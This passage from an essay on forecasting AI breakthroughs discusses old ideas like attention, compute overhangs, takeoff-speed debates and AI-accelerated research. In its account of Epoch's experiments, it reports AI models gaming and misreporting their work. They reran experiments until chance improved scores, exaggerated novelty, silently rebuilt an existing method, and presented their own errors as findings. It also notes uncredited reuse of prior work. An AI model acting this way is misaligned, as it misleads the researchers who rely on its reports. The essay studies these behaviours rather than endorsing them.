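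For 24% of the documents, the experts gave a 4 or 5 and the earlier papers' authors confirmed the overlap. The share was 36% when cases where those authors couldn't be reached were included. None of the documents credited the work they resembled, and those that scored 5 had passed an automated novelty check. In an earlier study that used the same proposal-writing method, experts who were not looking for copying had rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi didn't put human proposals through the same search, so we can't tell whether people would have done better. Either way, AI could make unacknowledged reuse far more common. It would also make strict rediscovery harder to define, because it is hard to say whether training a model on a paper counts as prior knowledge of it.

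Testing neglected ideas is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method. At roughly $2 an hour, that is $6,000 per attempt, so trying 1,000 neglected ideas would cost about $6 million. A large AI company could easily afford that, but the value of the exercise depends on how far the company can trust the results.

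Suppose 10 of 1,000 ideas would work, and a small experiment is passed by 80% of the ideas that would work and 10% of those that wouldn't. Then 8 good ideas and 99 others pass. The company has 107 candidates for larger, more expensive tests, each with about a 7.5% chance of working. The two good ideas that failed may be the ones that help only at scale.

Epoch's results suggest that current systems are noisier than this. Epoch had two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, try to match the gain from a recent human method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither had seen the SDPO paper. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 35% of the gain, or 15% after Epoch adjusted for its slower training, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 found no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments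 until chance produced a better score, and both wrote reports that exaggerated the novelty of their methods.

Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training also fell short of the original. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results, much as Hinton first gave up on backpropagation after discouraging experiments. Epoch tested only one target method, so the percentages could be quite different for another.

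Models also struggle to pick out what matters. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into usable experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An automated search that made the same mistake when testing an old idea would record that the idea doesn't work.

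The next round, in November, included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. Reusing existing ideas is no handicap when the aim is to revive old ones, but relying on first attempts is a serious one, because many old ideas needed a change before they worked, such as replacing a switch with a smooth curve.

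There is some evidence that searching widely helps. *FML-bench* (2025), a set of eight machine learning research tasks for AI agents, found that agents that tried a greater variety of changes often achieved larger gains. The tools are also improving quickly. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot by the AI evaluation organisation METR in which people working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. Their task was to make a training program run faster, which can be measured by timing it. Automated search will probably help first with problems like that, where a machine can try thousands of unlikely ideas and check whether each one works.

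### Many long shots

Forecasters can know a lot about where a field is going without being able to name the winning idea. By 2021 it was reasonable to expect that somebody would find a less compute-intensive mechanism to use alongside softmax attention. Softmax attention needed a lot of compute for long texts, many groups were working on the problem, and the fast-weight equations had been published. Choosing among RetNet, Mamba2, Gated DeltaNet and other designs would have been much harder, and most of them did not yet exist.

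If ten groups pursue different ideas for solving a problem, and each has an independent 20% chance of success, any one of them will probably fail. But the chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89%. An observer can therefore be fairly confident that the problem will be solved, even though an investor who has to back one group can't be confident of choosing one that succeeds.

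The 89% figure holds only if the ideas fail for separate reasons. If they all need the same thing and it isn't available, they fail together, and adding more ideas hardly helps. In 1989, ten rival designs for recognising a thousand kinds of object in photographs would have been little better than one, because no computer could have trained any of them.

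## How much warning old ideas give forecasters

Forecasters who can't name the next breakthrough may still get some warning of it if the winning idea starts to work a few years before it matters. The lag between an idea and its success is useful as a warning only once something happens that would make a sensible person watch that idea more closely than the many other neglected ones. The median lag of 27 years for the parts of DeepSeek's model may therefore overstate how much warning forecasters had.

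### The wait, the uptake and the rollout

We can split each lag into three intervals. The first, the wait, runs from an idea's publication to the first result that competes with the best existing methods. The second, the uptake, lasts until most people working on the problem use the idea. The third, the rollout, lasts until the public notices a new ability.

| | Convolutional networks | Attention |
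|---|---|---|
| Publication | 1979, Fukushima's design | 1991, Schmidhuber's fast weights |
| First competitive result | 2011, traffic signs | 2014, translation |
| Wide adoption | 2014 | 2018 |
| Public notice | 2016, AlphaGo | 2022, ChatGPT |
| Wait, uptake and rollout in years | 32, 3, 2 | 23, 4, 4 |

By 2014 nearly every leading entry in the ImageNet contest used convolutional networks. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that used them to analyze the board, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol before a huge audience. Bahdanau's 2014 translation system roughly matched the best conventional ones. By the end of 2018 Transformers held the records on many standard language tests. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If we date attention from Nadaraya and Watson's work, the wait grows to 50 years and the other two intervals don't change.

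Before fast weights broke out, an observer had almost no evidence for predicting whether or when they would. The 1991 experiments were far too small to show what the idea could do with language, and it looked no more promising in 2010 than in 1992. A long wait also doesn't mean that a breakthrough is near. If an idea has a 3% chance of breaking out each year regardless of its age, the remaining wait averages 33 years, whether the idea appeared last week or 30 years ago.

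The usable warning was therefore about five years for convolutional networks and eight for attention. These figures depend on the task. Convolutional networks were already good at reading digits in 1989, and if we count that as their first competitive result, the wait for that result falls to ten years and the uptake period rises to 25. A forecaster in 1995 could see that the networks read cheques well, but not when they would be able to recognise photographs.

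### Weak versions usually come first

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known argument for ample warning in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds". He predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. The world economy grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of 19% a year. If Christiano is right, people will live through a boom of that size before the most extreme changes arrive.

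Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already be enormously valuable. The obvious counterexample is human evolution, since chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have never developed advanced technology. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build things, whereas AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to improve more smoothly. This gradual improvement could still be over within a few years.

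The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020). The group measured each jump by how many years it was ahead of the earlier trend. For example, if a record of 600 had been rising by two a year and reached 800 five years later, it would have made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

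Of the 38 trends the group examined, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a century or more. The group found 88 jumps of at least ten years, but many were in patchy data where the trend is hard to determine. Only ten events caused a jump of more than a century that clearly broke with an established trend. One was the atomic bomb, which was about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight.

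Jumps that large and clear appeared in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share for technology in general is probably much lower. Its two AI trends were the strength of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and accuracy in the ImageNet contest, and neither had a jump of even ten years.

The ImageNet result is less reassuring than it sounds. The winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, then to 15.3% with AlexNet in 2012. The last drop equalled more than four years of progress at the previous year's rate, which puts AlexNet about three years ahead of the trend, though that trend rests on only two points. A three-year lead is too small to count in a survey of ships and bridges, but it would upset most plans in a field where the compute needed for a given result has been halving about every eight months.

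Compute is a second reason to expect warning. If new abilities mostly need larger training runs, outsiders can watch companies buy the chips and build the data centres. AlexNet needed almost three million times as much arithmetic as the 1989 digit reader, and anyone could follow the price of arithmetic in the years between them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI for decades, went through the essay line by line in 2021 and then argued about it with Christiano. In the transcript, Yudkowsky's main objection is that a forerunner with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the impact. He asks which cryptocurrency had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and did a tenth as much business. An almost-critical nuclear reactor existed only about an hour before the first critical one.

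The history of machine learning supports Yudkowsky on this point. Schmidhuber's 1991 rule contained much of the mathematics of attention but had almost none of its impact. But Christiano was writing about slightly weaker systems, not older designs, and language models have so far fitted his picture fairly well. GPT-3, ChatGPT and their successors each did part of what the next one did, and investment grew along with them. His forecast about world output is still unresolved. He wasn't sure of it himself at the time of the debate, and gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

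### Why experts miss what is close

Weak versions of an idea don't help forecasters who misread them. *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives two examples of people who misjudged their own work. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction. He oversaw the first such reaction three years later.

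Yudkowsky argues that "I don't see how to do this" feels the same whether the answer is two years away or fifty. The date of a breakthrough also depends on what the best-informed people know, while most forecasts come from people with average knowledge. Tools also improve quickly, so a problem's difficulty today is a poor guide to its difficulty in five years. Yudkowsky guessed that one student could do in a week what the whole field of neural networks could barely do five years earlier.

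He once asked a panel of famous AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, one named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything. Another named Winograd schemas, puzzles such as working out what "it" means in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". Programs solved 50% to 60% of them at the time, and the panellist was confident that none would reach 80% or 90% within two years. Language models reached about 90% in 2019, so the forecast seems to have held, but by less than a year.

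Wright and Fermi are hand-picked examples, and plenty of people have made the opposite mistake. Yudkowsky accepts this, since he claims that confident long-range forecasts carry little information in either direction. That is a good reason to distrust a fifty-year forecast, but signs can still appear in the last few years, and Fermi's project had a very clear one. A reactor can sustain itself only if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average. Fermi's team measured 0.87 in a test pile in autumn 1941 and slightly more than 1 by the following summer, months before the first chain reaction. Only insiders could watch the number rise, because the project was secret.

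### When an idea meets an overhang

An overhang is a stock of compute or data already large enough for an idea to work as soon as someone tries it. Convolutional networks had no overhang in 1989, and their results improved over decades, roughly as fast as computers did. If nobody had thought of them until 2012, the first serious attempt might have produced AlexNet within months.

Learning from checked answers is probably the best recent example of an overhang. The rule dates from 1992, and in 2017 it improved a database-query system by only about two percentage points. By 2024, companies had large language models that could solve some hard problems by luck. In September of that year, 32 years after the rule appeared, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Within about five months, by February 2025, Google, DeepSeek and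 Anthropic had all released reasoning models of their own. The public had noticed by January, when DeepSeek's app topped the American download chart.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about future AI, describes a far more extreme scenario. He expects a new kind of AI to overtake language models, and guesses that one gaming GPU would be enough to train it to human level. He also thinks that once the approach was doing anything impressive, reaching superintelligence (AI far better than people at essentially everything) would take at most 30 person-years of research, or between zero and two years of calendar time.

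Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex is a fairly uniform learning system, and one basic design learned farming, physics and computing without modification. So an efficient, general learning method must exist, although nobody knows how it works. He also argues that such a system would have to learn most things for itself instead of imitating human text, so most of the job would be getting it to work at all. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, for example, needed little extra work to go from skilled to superhuman.

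Byrnes argues that such a powerful method could exist even if nobody has found it yet. He admits that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but points to wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin, which people could have invented years earlier. He also argues that a long search doesn't mean the answer must be complicated, since many mathematical proofs took a lot of work to find but look elegant in hindsight.

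Christiano's argument suggests another objection. If speed, size and ease of copying are such great advantages, developers would use them early to make up for an immature method, and useful but flawed versions would appear first. Byrnes replies that something specific would have to slow later progress, and he can't see what. In the discussion under *Foom and Doom 1*, a critic answers that many of Christiano's points apply to any kind of AI, not just language models, and finds the case for such a short final stretch unconvincing.

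The critic's argument seems stronger. The brain shows that an efficient method is possible, but not that the first working version would be efficient. In machine learning, efficiency has usually come later. After seven years of improvements, researchers needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet. A new approach would therefore probably work first in a large, expensive form at a company with many chips, where at least the staff would have warning. Overhangs do occur, but in the known cases they shortened the warning to months rather than eliminating it.

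### From a detectable gain to a decisive one

A rough calculation shows how much an overhang matters. Suppose a new design's advantage, measured as a compute-equivalent gain, doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, roughly as Gundlach's group found for Transformers over LSTMs. Suppose also that researchers can reliably detect a gain of 1.5, and that a gain of 10 is decisive because a rival without the idea would need ten times the budget to keep up.

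Going from 1.5 to 10 takes about 2.7 doublings, and so 2.7 tenfold increases in compute, which is a factor of about 550. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told the Limitless Podcast that, by some estimates, the compute behind the leading systems has grown fourfold every year. At that rate the lab needs

log 550 / log 4 ≈ 4.5 years

The answer changes a lot with the assumptions. These are the years of warning for different rates of growth:

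| Effect of ten times more compute on the advantage | Compute doubles each year | Compute grows fourfold | Compute grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies it by 1.5 | 15.5 | 7.8 | 4.7 |
| Multiplies it by 2 | 9.1 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Multiplies it by 4 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

The ideas that matter most at scale therefore give the least warning, and so does a spending boom.

The table also assumes that the lab tests the idea in its largest training run every year, which nobody does with an unproven idea. If the lab instead tries new ideas in runs a thousand times smaller, there are three tenfold steps between the small run and the largest one, so the advantage doubles three times. When the small test first shows an advantage of 1.5, a full-size run would already have an advantage of 12. The 4.5 years would then shrink to the time it takes to plan and finish one big run.

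A careful lab can recover some of that time by testing at several sizes. Suppose three small runs, each ten times larger than the last, give advantages of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2. Most researchers would drop the new design, because it did worse in the first two runs and only slightly better in the third. But if the trend continues, its advantage will be almost 10 after three more tenfold increases in size. How fast the advantage grows is a better sign than any single result, although a trend based on three small runs can easily be wrong.

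### Forecasters' records

Early forecasters of AI were mostly too optimistic. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the original predictions. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years. But Muehlhauser also found that later writers often exaggerate the early hype. In the most notorious quotation, from a magazine article, Marvin Minsky promises human-level intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky said the quotation was made up.

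Since 2021 forecasters have mostly erred the other way, by underestimating progress. That August the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt published predictions from a paid forecasting contest. The best model then solved 6.9% of the problems in MATH, a collection of high-school competition questions. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual figure was 50.3%. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. However, progress in making image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures was slower than they had expected.

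Christiano and Yudkowsky also recorded different forecasts of whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best high-school students, by 2025. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores. Yudkowsky was closer, but one event that he thought twice as likely as Christiano did is weak evidence about whose view of progress is right. The more useful lesson is that, less than four years beforehand, both thought it unlikely.

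Progress in mathematics was then even faster. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could solve barely any problems in a high-school contest in 2024. The Olympiad gold came in 2025. In 2026 AI began to settle open problems, and in September it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. Weak versions appeared at every stage, as Christiano would predict, but each lasted about a year.

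Patel concluded that AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to equal the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that current models do best, because companies want methods that work and don't much care about new theory. One weakness in the comparison is that a computer can check a proof completely, whereas a small training experiment can give the wrong answer about what will happen at scale.

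Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind is more sceptical. In the conversation published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at 10% to 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, puts it above 50%. Patel gives Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040. Erdil doubts that AI systems could keep finding better methods on a fixed stock of chips for long enough to produce, say, ten years of progress in six months. In effect, Erdil doubts that the present overhang is that large.

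Christiano, the leading advocate of gradual progress, has moved closer to Kokotajlo's view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary that Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down.

Larger groups of experts have also changed their forecasts quickly. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put that date 13 years later, so the estimate is too imprecise to plan around.

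Correcting for past errors is also risky. Someone who learned from the 1960s to discount optimistic forecasts would have done badly in 2021, and the current run of overly cautious forecasts could end as well. In November 2026, Erdil and Kokotajlo had access to much the same public evidence, and it was strong enough to alarm them both. Their forecasts still differed by a factor of at least two and a half, because the evidence wasn't strong enough to fix a date.

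### What secrecy and AI-run research hide

The dates for convolutional networks and attention come from published papers, but leading AI companies now keep many of their methods private. Outsiders may therefore not learn that an idea has produced competitive results until a finished product appears. OpenAI didn't publish the training method behind o1-preview. Reuters had reported on an internal project called Q* in November 2023, and in July 2024 it reported that the project's successor was about reasoning. Attentive readers had some warning, but not enough information to reproduce the work. Rivals still caught up within months of the release, so secrecy seems to hide an idea's early success better than it protects the company's lead.

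In autumn 2026 METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the main findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies.

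Outsiders can't fully check these numbers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. That is understandable, but facts that would help a competitor would often help a forecaster too.

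AI models can also cross a formal warning threshold before the public hears about it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months later. If research is moving at double speed, that delay covers about eight months of progress at the old rate.

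AI-run research shortens the later intervals as well as hiding them. Suppose an idea normally takes four years to go from a first competitive result to a public capability, three for research and one for building data centres and products. If AI doubles the speed of research but building still takes a year, the total falls to two and a half years. If research becomes ten times as fast, the total falls to about 1.3 years. Most of the remaining warning would then come from physical work, unless the chips are already in place.

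The wait between an old idea and the breakthrough that uses it may also shrink. Patel reports that Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, has half-finished an essay on how someone could have invented the Transformer two years earlier. If Douglas is right, an automated system that connected the right papers would have produced it in 2015. Forecasters would have had less warning, since Bahdanau's attention paper would have been only a year old.

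### Signs worth watching

The best sign that an idea is about to matter is that its advantage grows over several increasingly large training runs, even if the advantage is still small or negative at the sizes tested so far. These results would help forecasters more than another list of neglected papers, but companies are increasingly likely to keep them private. The next best sign is that rival companies build the idea into models they release, as Moonshot and Alibaba both did with linear attention.

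Forecasters should also estimate the overhang directly, by comparing the largest training runs with the runs researchers use to test new ideas. There is far more room for surprise when the largest runs are 100,000 times bigger than when they are only ten times bigger. Forecasters can roughly estimate the size of the largest runs from spending on chips and data centres, even when a company publishes nothing about its methods.

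Measures of the current pace of research matter more than the age of any idea. Anthropic's policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that the company seems to have met that threshold, although Anthropic had written only that it "may imminently" do so. Patel cites Anthropic's figure that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts METR's measured speed-up several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which many readers had considered far too aggressive. Repeated measurements by outsiders, at more than one company and with fewer redactions, would be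 among the most useful warnings.

Every year, experts could answer Yudkowsky's two-year question in writing by listing specific things they are confident nobody will do within two years. Such a list is easy to score and doesn't require knowing which idea will succeed. If people start doing the listed things within months, the experts' longer estimates are probably too long as well.
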